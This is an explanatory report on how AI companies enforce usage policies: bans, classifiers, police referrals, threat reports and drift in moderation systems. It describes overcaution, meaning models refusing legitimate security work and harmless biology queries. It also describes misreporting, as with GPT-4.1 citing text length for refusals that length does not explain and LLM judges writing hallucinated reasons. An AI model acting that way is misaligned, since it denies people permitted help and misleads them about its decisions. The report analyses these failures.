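Enforcement starts with the model, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) gives an example from February. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and those reports gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

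Separate systems check what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. Anthropic uses versions of its own model, Claude, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several of these at once during a conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm. Anthropic calls them all classifiers, although the prompted versions are LLM judges.

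The next step, at least at OpenAI, is human review. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a closer look. But in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated six days later, the company says only that its team "may review flagged content", so a person may not look at every flag.

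OpenAI can respond with a warning, limit what the user can share or do, or close the account. After a ban, it also tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, using structured criteria and sometimes the advice of mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. In the scam example, one model could refuse to build the login page, another could flag the account, and a person could decide whether to ban it.

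### Anthropic's count of banned accounts

Anthropic regularly publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are far higher than the company's figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from the company's rounded numbers.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Overturn rate |
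|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic, then rose more than sixteenfold within a year. At 63,000 bans a day, Anthropic would need about 650 reviewers on duty every day to spend five minutes on each, so software probably makes most of these decisions.

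Anthropic doesn't break down the total of 11.4 million banned users by reason. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Many of the banned users may therefore have done nothing harmful with Claude. The description accompanying the 2025 figures up to June mentioned only the usage policy, and later editions added the other grounds. That change can't explain the latest jump, because the fuller description already applied to the 1.45 million bans in late 2025.

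About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period in the table. If the increase in bans came mainly from accounts that spammers had opened in bulk, the share appealing would probably have fallen, since few spammers would contest thousands of bans. The overturn rate more than tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to reverse a ban.

The 42,000 reversals are roughly a minimum for the number of wrongful bans, as YouTube's reinstated videos were in 2020. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, the total would be about 1.2 million, but people who know they broke a rule are presumably less likely to appeal. The true number is very uncertain. Anthropic also gives no estimate of the violations it missed, so readers can't tell whether the 11.4 million bans reflect more misuse, better detection or a lower threshold.

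### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no comparable count of bans or appeals. It lists 126,597 child safety reports that OpenAI made in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same months, 84% of them after an image matched a known hash. OpenAI's higher total could reflect more users, more uploaded images or better detection. Governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' conversations or files, and 620 for other data.

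OpenAI publishes separate data for the EU under the Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company classes warnings as suspensions of service and counts each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content. The reported number of suspensions is therefore higher than the number of people who lost access.

Google's public reporting under the same law mostly concerns older products. Its EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot. Google has reported on misuse of Gemini separately. In January 2025, its Threat Intelligence Group described how state-backed hackers were using the model, much as OpenAI's threat reports do for its own models.

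### Threat reports

These reports describe selected cases in detail. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) recounts that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT for other work, such as forging supposedly leaked documents and writing scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false stories spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

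The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They asked ChatGPT to improve drafts and write pitches to editors. Real freelancers often make such requests, so a classifier that checked only one of them would be unlikely to flag it. OpenAI had other evidence, such as the accounts' apparent origin in Iran and their use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

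People running influence campaigns sometimes gave OpenAI evidence of their activities through what they wrote with ChatGPT. The Russian accounts mostly used it to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In these reports, the operatives boasted of getting false stories into the news, and OpenAI then investigated the campaigns' actual impact. Most of the Iranian comments on social media drew few likes or replies, but one outlet that published work by the false journalists had nearly two million Facebook followers.

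Outsiders can sometimes check a company's account of an influence operation because, unusually, part of the activity is public. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group of banned accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none of them had ever heard of it, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

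Such checks support the cases OpenAI chose to publish, but they don't show how many operations it missed. The earliest known Iranian article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, the month of the announcement. The fake journalists had been publishing for more than a year, although they may not have used ChatGPT the whole time.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning". Employees reviewed the conversations and banned the account but didn't contact the police. In February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban in the same month as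 the shooting.

Nobody disputes this sequence, but accounts of how OpenAI made the decision conflict. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, maintained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), the group decided against it, while The Next Web (2026), drawing on the Journal's report, wrote that some of the employees had recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders decided not to.

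*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints filed on 2 September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part. His denials, as Bond quotes them, do not address whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

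The automated system had already found the account, so a better classifier wouldn't have changed the decision in June 2025. The dispute is about the threshold that people applied afterwards. Detection did fail later, when the user got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the user was publicly named as the attacker.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which would have been before the attack. She doesn't mention any review of accounts OpenAI had already banned, though the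 company could have used the revised criteria to re-examine them.

The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" and has argued for a national threshold for reporting. This would shift the decision about how much risk justifies a report from OpenAI to a government.

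### Referrals to the police

Lower thresholds for referral will also lead companies to report more harmless people to the police. Attackers are even rarer than violating posts, so a tiny error rate is enough to make most referrals wrong. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack. If the company refers 90 of them, but also one in every 100,000 of the other users, fewer than 2% of the people it refers will be planning an attack.

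OpenAI seems to be much more selective than in this example. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and didn't disclose which countries were involved or how many cases led to arrests. Without the outcomes, outsiders can't calculate how often a referral was justified. Even an arrest would be weak evidence, because the police may act on the same messages that alarmed the company.

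OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The woman had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a report by USA Today. These messages gave the police evidence from outside the chatbot that supported OpenAI's judgement. The referral led to a guilty plea in August to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and the man received eight years' probation.

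Brazilian authorities arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation.

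The Florida police likewise received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter, because a threat in a story that ChatGPT was helping to write means something different from the same words in a conversation about a real person. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to judge messages in the context of the whole conversation, so the police should be able to as well.

On 30 October OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. Ending a chat is a milder response than a ban, and the model can do it during the conversation.

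### Security researchers and biologists

People who defend computer systems often need the same information as people who attack them. A security researcher may ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real before telling the manufacturer. A criminal could send an identical request. Even a model that understood the request perfectly could not tell the two apart from the text, because they differ in who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

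OpenAI polices the use of its models for security work partly by checking who is asking. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) presented a pilot scheme for defensive security work that verifies individuals' identities automatically, alongside stronger safeguards for all users. OpenAI later expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled software without the source code. The release implies that the standard model was refusing some legitimate work.

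Verifying users affects which requests a company should refuse because it lowers the probability of misuse. Suppose that 10% of the people who request a certain kind of exploit are criminals, but only 0.1% of verified users who request it are. If helping a criminal does 50 times as much harm as refusing a researcher, the company should refuse any request with more than about a 2% chance of being malicious. It would then refuse the general public and help verified users, even though their requests are identical.

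The case for giving verified users a less strict model depends on those users being safer. An identity check establishes a person's name but not their intentions, and somebody could steal a verified account. Students, independent researchers and people who don't want to give an AI company their identity documents would still get the stricter model. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a more capable model for defenders, but only as a limited preview.

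Biologists have a similar problem, which average error rates can hide. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in every million. If 100 of those million queries came from virologists working on dangerous pathogens, the classifiers could refuse all 100 without pushing the overall rate above 0.05%. A fair test would measure false positives separately for the professions the filters are most likely to affect. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme that offered vetted customers a less restricted version of the model for life science research.

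### What outsiders can check

Usually only the user and the company can see a ChatGPT conversation, so nobody else can judge whether a ban was fair or whether the company missed a violation. With a public Facebook post, other people may have seen it before Facebook removed it, and researchers may have saved a copy. An AI company could estimate how many violations it misses by checking a random sample of conversations, as a platform can with posts, but a person or a model would have to examine the private chats of people nobody suspects.

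Users can report harmful answers, though this may achieve little. In September 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports about ChatGPT's answers. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company replied to one within two weeks, without saying which. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had reviewed the others without replying.

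European law will require more disclosure about ChatGPT, though perhaps not about most conversations. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks and give approved researchers access to data. According to Pinsent Masons, it will also need an independent audit every year, and regulators can demand information. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that people often use the chatbot without searching the web, and it is unclear whether the duties extend to those chats. Anthropic's EU report covers only the parts of its Claude.ai service that fall under the act.

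OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. It hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans, and Rijo observes that the company can decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand records that AI companies don't publish. It sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The subjects include safeguarding practices, security incidents, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC could use the documents to check whether the companies enforce their policies the way they tell customers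 they do. But it collects such material as possible evidence for a lawsuit, so the public may never see most of it.

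## How enforcement drifts over time

Enforcement drifts when what a system enforces, or how accurately it does so, changes over time without a matching change in the published rule. A platform that measures its error rate in January therefore can't assume the figure still holds in December, even if nobody has edited the policy. Drift has four main causes: language and events change while the model stays the same, the company or its supplier updates the model, the company changes its policy without announcing it, and engineers retrain the system on labels that the system itself helped to produce.

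One way to detect drift is to store a set of posts and run them through the system again at intervals. Since the posts stay the same, the system must have changed if the verdicts change by more than the ordinary noise between runs. Removal counts are a less reliable sign of drift because they also rise when users break the rules more often.

| Cause | Verdicts on the stored posts | Other signs in the data |
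|---|---|---|
| Language and events move on | No change | More errors on recent posts, mostly those with new words or events |
| Model update | Sudden change, often across many subjects | Scores shift even on posts far from any rule |
| Unannounced policy change | Sudden change, mostly on one subject | Several of the company's models may change at about the same time |
| Retraining on the system's own labels | Small changes in the same direction after each retraining | Agreement with the system's labels stays high while agreement with independent reviewers falls |

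These patterns can overlap. A company may implement a new policy by updating the model, and an outsider who sees only the verdicts often can't tell a deliberate change from a side effect of the update.

### New words and events

Suppose people on the invented website start calling inhalers by a nickname from a television series that came out after the model was trained. Nothing in its training connects the nickname with medicines, so the model lets the offers through. The same happens with slang that users coin to avoid filters.

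Alloula and colleagues built a dataset called NovelPrompts to test whether judges can make up for such gaps. It contains 194 chatbot requests in English with terms or events from after July 2024, which is close to when the tested judges' training data ends. One term is "Bombakhalas", defined in the dataset as something crazy that is about to finish. The judges saw each request on its own, then with a correct explanation of the term, and then with an explanation taken from a different request.

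The correct explanations raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with them. Some weaker models, such as Cohere's Command A, came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once they had the explanations. The irrelevant explanations made little difference, so the benefit came from the information, not the longer prompt. Even with the correct explanation, most verdicts stayed the same.

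The experiment didn't compare the new requests with equally hard older ones, so the gain of 0.06 doesn't measure how much accuracy a judge loses over time. Some judges reached an F1 of up to 0.67 without any help, perhaps because they had met the terms in training or could guess them from the rest of the sentence. Still, the result suggests that a platform can recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a glossary to the prompt, without retraining. The system will keep misjudging a new term until somebody notices it and writes an entry.

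### Model updates and fixed thresholds

A model update can change the number of removals even if the new model is no better or worse at telling violations from permitted posts. Suppose a website's classifier scores a million posts a day and removes the 2,000 that score 0.90 or more, of which 1,800 are violations. Another 1,500 posts score between 0.87 and 0.90, and 900 of them are violations. Engineers then install a version that ranks the posts in the same order but scores each one 0.03 higher. If the threshold stays at 0.90, the classifier now removes 3,500 posts a day, of which 2,700 are violations.

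| | Old model, threshold 0.90 | New model, threshold 0.90 | New model, threshold 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 2,000 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Violations removed | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Permitted posts removed | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Precision | 90% | 77% | 90% |

Removals rise by 75% and wrongful removals quadruple, although no rule has changed and users are behaving as before. If $N(\tau)$ is the number of posts that scored at least $\tau$ under the old model, and the update adds $\delta$ to every score, the number of removals becomes

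$$N_{\text{new}}(\tau) = N(\tau - \delta)$$

The update therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by $\delta$, and raising the threshold to 0.93 restores the old verdicts. Real updates also change the order of the posts, so no new threshold would restore every verdict.

Perspective API, Google's service for rating the toxicity of comments, is the best-documented real case. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues took about 99,000 short texts that Perspective had scored by September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 texts had dropped below that threshold, and only 232 had risen above it. A publisher that hid everything above 0.5 would have hidden slightly more than half as many of these texts as before, without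 changing its settings.

Many of the changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began by describing arthropods as invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several texts with compound swear words that had scored low now scored above 0.5. The service seems to have become more accurate, but its users needed to know about the change because a threshold they had chosen for the old scores now let different comments through.

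The updates also changed how language models ranked against each other. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs about six months after HELM's release, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, had a mailing group for announcements but warned that it couldn't report every update, and users couldn't go back to an earlier version.

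OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for categories such as violence and self-harm, changed in the opposite direction. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran the same Wikipedia texts through two versions of it. The older version, whose results they dated to July 2024, flagged 12 of 3,774 texts (0.32%). The newer one flagged 90 (2.38%) in June 2025 and nearly the same number in each full run until September. The results jumped once and then stayed stable, as would be expected from a model update.

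### Unannounced policy changes

Dai and colleagues collected the Wikipedia texts for AI Watchman, a public system that monitors which subjects AI models refuse to write about. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 subjects that Chinese censors often suppress online. For these 421 topics they gathered 3,121 Wikipedia pages, fixed the version of each page and had the text translated into Chinese. (The total of 3,774 apparently counts a page once for every topic it belongs to.)

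Every two weeks, the system asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each Wikipedia page. It recorded a refusal if it found an error code or a known refusal phrase such as "I can't repeat". Every week, it also sent the text alone to the moderation endpoint. Wikipedia pages suit this test because their tone is neutral, so a refusal is more likely to reflect the subject than abusive wording.

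From July to September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the texts and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On the sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused about 31%, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1, which Dai and colleagues treat as confirmation of OpenAI's announcement that it would. But most of the difference comes from refusals that cited the length of the text, which made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models' rates would be a little over 1%. Length may not have been the real reason for those refusals, however. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length and complexity, yet it repeated longer pages on more than 380 occasions.

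The system also detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 had previously refused none of the pages on abortion, but on 2 September it refused 20% of them, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The refusals cited dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30%.

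Dai and colleagues can only guess at the causes. They suggest that OpenAI may have responded to pressure over the war in Gaza, and they note that Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills in the week GPT-5's refusals rose. Such coincidences are weak evidence of a policy change. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise on Israel, which is evidence against a company-wide decision, although OpenAI could have been testing a change on one model.

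The percentages also come from very small samples of about ten pages per topic at most, so the rise on Israel amounts to four pages or fewer. The run on 18 August covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 texts, so it is a poor baseline. AI Watchman asked for each page only once per run, and over the summer GPT-4.1 refused 5.6% of the pages on some dates and repeated them on others.

Dai and colleagues checked abortion refusals more thoroughly by sending GPT-4.1 the same pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and it never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in any regular run. They conclude that abortion refusals probably rose. But there were no equivalent repeats from August, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

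One of AI Watchman's creators has since described the findings more cautiously. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, write that refusals on Israel "may have" increased, and that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their earlier level after a week. A rise that short looks more like chance or a temporary fault than a new policy. They now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly monitoring costs $11,180 to $14,300 a year with one attempt per page, so 15 to 25 attempts would cost roughly $170,000 to $360,000.

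Newer models have superseded GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the version of DeepSeek in the study, so the study's refusal rates describe the summer of 2025, not current systems. Refusals are also becoming a less useful measure, because models increasingly offer a summary or leave out part of a text instead of refusing. When asked to repeat a page on Taiwan, DeepSeek wrote a different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman doesn't count such answers as refusals, so its refusal rates could fall even if a model withholds as much as before.

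### Training on the system's own labels

Suppose the website's model wrongly removes 100 posts offering spacers, plastic tubes that fit onto an inhaler and contain no medicine. Five users appeal and win. If engineers treat every removal that wasn't overturned as correct, the next training set will contain 95 spacer posts marked as violations and five marked as permitted. The retrained model will remove spacer posts more consistently, and its accuracy will appear to improve when engineers test it against those labels. Violations that the model misses can make it remove fewer violations in the future, because they enter the training data as permitted posts.

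Human decisions interrupt this loop only if reviewers make them independently. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may simply accept it.

Perspective was part of a larger loop involving many research groups. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to filter language models' training text in 29 of them and to evaluate models in 61. Others used its scores as training labels for new toxicity detectors, then tested those detectors against Perspective or benchmarks it had labelled.

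Perspective flagged African-American English too often, so filtering training text with it removed more of that dialect and left models with fewer examples to learn it from. If researchers then used Perspective to grade a detector, a detector with the same bias would score well. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of this loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search, so nobody yet knows how much it worsened the original errors.

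### The end of Perspective API

Perspective will stop working on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. The company stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits in February, and it won't directly help users move to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, including some from newspapers' comment sections.

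A site that relied on Perspective needs new thresholds as well as a new classifier, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier doesn't mean the same thing as 0.7 from another. Even Perspective's own scores were easy to misread, because Jigsaw scaled them against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean about an 8% chance on a site where one comment in 100 is toxic. A site replacing Perspective therefore needs to label some of its own comments and use the results to choose a new threshold.

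According to Hartmann and colleagues, none of the alternatives to Perspective is a direct substitute. Detoxify, an open model, covers seven languages to Perspective's 18, and its developers warn that it marks swearing as toxic regardless of the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but its categories are fixed and OpenAI can change the model behind it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy, so each site must define toxicity itself. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users who asked about the closure were advised to switch to general language models.

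Researchers are losing the ability to repeat old measurements. To preserve some of them, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Anyone can compare a new classifier with these scores, but nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective after the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave its labellers.

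### Detecting and limiting drift

The easiest way to catch model updates that would otherwise go unnoticed is to rescore a fixed test set regularly. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks like HELM rescore a control set whenever they add a model, and rescore all earlier results if the control scores have changed. A platform could do the same every week with a few thousand stored posts. But a fixed set can't show that language has changed, since it contains none of the new words. If the posts become public, developers may also train on them, which would make the model look more stable than it is.

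A customer can also test whether a supplier has changed a model without running any posts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the first word or word fragment of the answer. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift in their averages shows that something has changed. Checking GPT-4.1 this way every hour would cost about $0.14 a year.

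One study tracked the output probabilities of 189 model services for more than four months and found changes at several providers, at rates ranging from about 0.8 a year per service at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. Many providers don't disclose these probabilities. For those services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses short prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in two different ways, since even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it favors. Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not why, or whether any moderation verdict changed with it.

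Pinning a version means continuing to use one named model instead of whichever is newest. This prevents planned updates from changing the verdicts, but the supplier still controls what runs under that name. Chauvin recounts in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that in January the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Together AI had announced the switch, but a customer who missed the announcement would have noticed only a change in the answers. Faults in the supplier's computers can also alter results. In 2025 such faults, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic took weeks to detect them.

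A platform can avoid this dependence by running an open model on its own machines, and it should store the prompt and threshold along with the model. But keeping the same model makes the problem of new words worse, because the model's knowledge isn't updated. The platform has to choose between consistent verdicts and a model that is current with its users' language. Before switching to a new version, it could test that version on both stored and recent posts and choose a new threshold at the same time.

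Change logs help people connect a shift in the data with its cause. A useful entry would give the date, what changed in the model, prompt, threshold or policy, and how many verdicts on the test set changed as a result. Test scores need dates too. Fan, Li and colleagues point out in *The Moving Target* (2026) that developers often carry a score over from one version of a model to the next without recording when they measured it. But a log covers only what the company knows about and chooses to disclose, so it would probably omit unannounced policy changes and faults that nobody has noticed.

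Only fresh human labels can show whether a system is still accurate on current posts. They are also the best defence against training a system on its own errors, provided the reviewers don't see its verdicts. The main drawback is the cost of labelling a large enough random sample. Reviewers' standards can also drift. For example, Meta's measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose after it improved reviewer training. A platform can check for this by mixing some old posts into each new sample. If reviewers now label the old posts differently, at least part of the apparent change in the model's accuracy is due to a change in the reviewers' standards.

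## Why automated decisions are hard to explain

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user may want to know which rule the platform applied, what in the post or the account's activity triggered it, and whether a person or a model decided. The platform can name the rule fairly easily, but the trigger is much harder to identify because a classifier may have combined dozens of signals, and an LLM judge can write a convincing reason that had no effect on its verdict. The platform ought to know who decided, but even that can be unclear if a reviewer merely clicked to accept a model's answer.

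### The duty to give reasons

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act normally requires a hosting service to send a statement of reasons when it restricts a user's content or account. The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, cite the law or contract term, and explain why the content breaks it. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision, and tell the user how to contest the outcome. The information must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but the platform doesn't have to reveal a model's score, threshold or prompt. The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes a lot of spam.

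The United States has no equivalent federal law, and an Instagram notice from Florida shows how much a platform can leave out. On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterm elections, Instagram suspended Latinos Con Angie, a page that the Democratic Senate candidate Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters, while her campaign was posting from a rally. According to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026), the notice said that her account or its activity "doesn't follow our Community Standards on account integrity". *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* (McMorris, 2026) reports that the notice gave no further details.

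| What Article 17 would require | What the notice contained |
|---|---|
| The restriction | Suspension, with the account disabled later unless she appealed |
| The rule | "Account integrity" |
| Why the account broke the rule | Nothing |
| The facts behind the decision | Nothing |
| Any use of automation | Nothing |
| How to contest the decision | An appeal by 25 April 2027 |

Nixon could deny breaking the rule, but she couldn't know whether Instagram suspected a false identity, a stolen password or a burst of automated posts. The page came back after about an hour. Two days later Meta still hadn't explained the suspension publicly.

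European users have a right to more explanation, but the gaps Trujillo and colleagues found in the EU's database of decisions suggest users don't always get it. The notices users receive may be more informative than these records. In July 2026, however, Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, described the removal of a Facebook account as "not only inexplicable: unexplained" (quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI*, 2026).

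### Finding the trigger

Some automated decisions have no simple trigger that a platform could disclose. Techdirt's *Kansas Reflector Mostly Admits That Meta’s Blocking Of Their Site Wasn’t Deliberate* describes how a combination of signals, each of which might not have mattered alone, led Meta's systems to block a news site. The signals, their weights and the thresholds probably change constantly, so the same page might pass a week later.

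Suppose the invented website's classifier adds 0.30 to a post's score for a new account, 0.35 for a price and 0.30 for the name of a medicine, and removes any post that scores 0.90 or more. A post with all three scores 0.95 and is removed, but it would have stayed up if any one of them were missing. The explanation "you mentioned a price" is therefore true but incomplete, because a user with an older account could have posted the same words.

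Engineers can look for triggers by experiment. They delete one element, run the system again and measure how far the probability of a violation falls:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{violation} \mid x) - P(\text{violation} \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x$ is the post with its account data, and $x_{-i}$ is the same input without element $i$. The method works for both classifiers and LLM judges, and it can give a user a definite explanation, such as "the post would have stayed up without the price". But if a post contains two phrases that would each be enough for removal, deleting either one changes nothing, and engineers could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. They also have to repeat each run because verdicts can change by chance. And they need the exact model, prompt and threshold that produced the original decision, which the platform may no longer have.

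### Whether written reasons match the verdict

These experiments are still useful when the judge is an LLM, because the reasons it writes out may be wrong. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its open model gpt-oss-safeguard can contain "hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. On the invented website, the model might remove an offer of a free inhaler and cite a limit of one medicine per household. The verdict would be correct, because the real policy bans giving medicines away, but the user would be arguing against a rule that doesn't exist.

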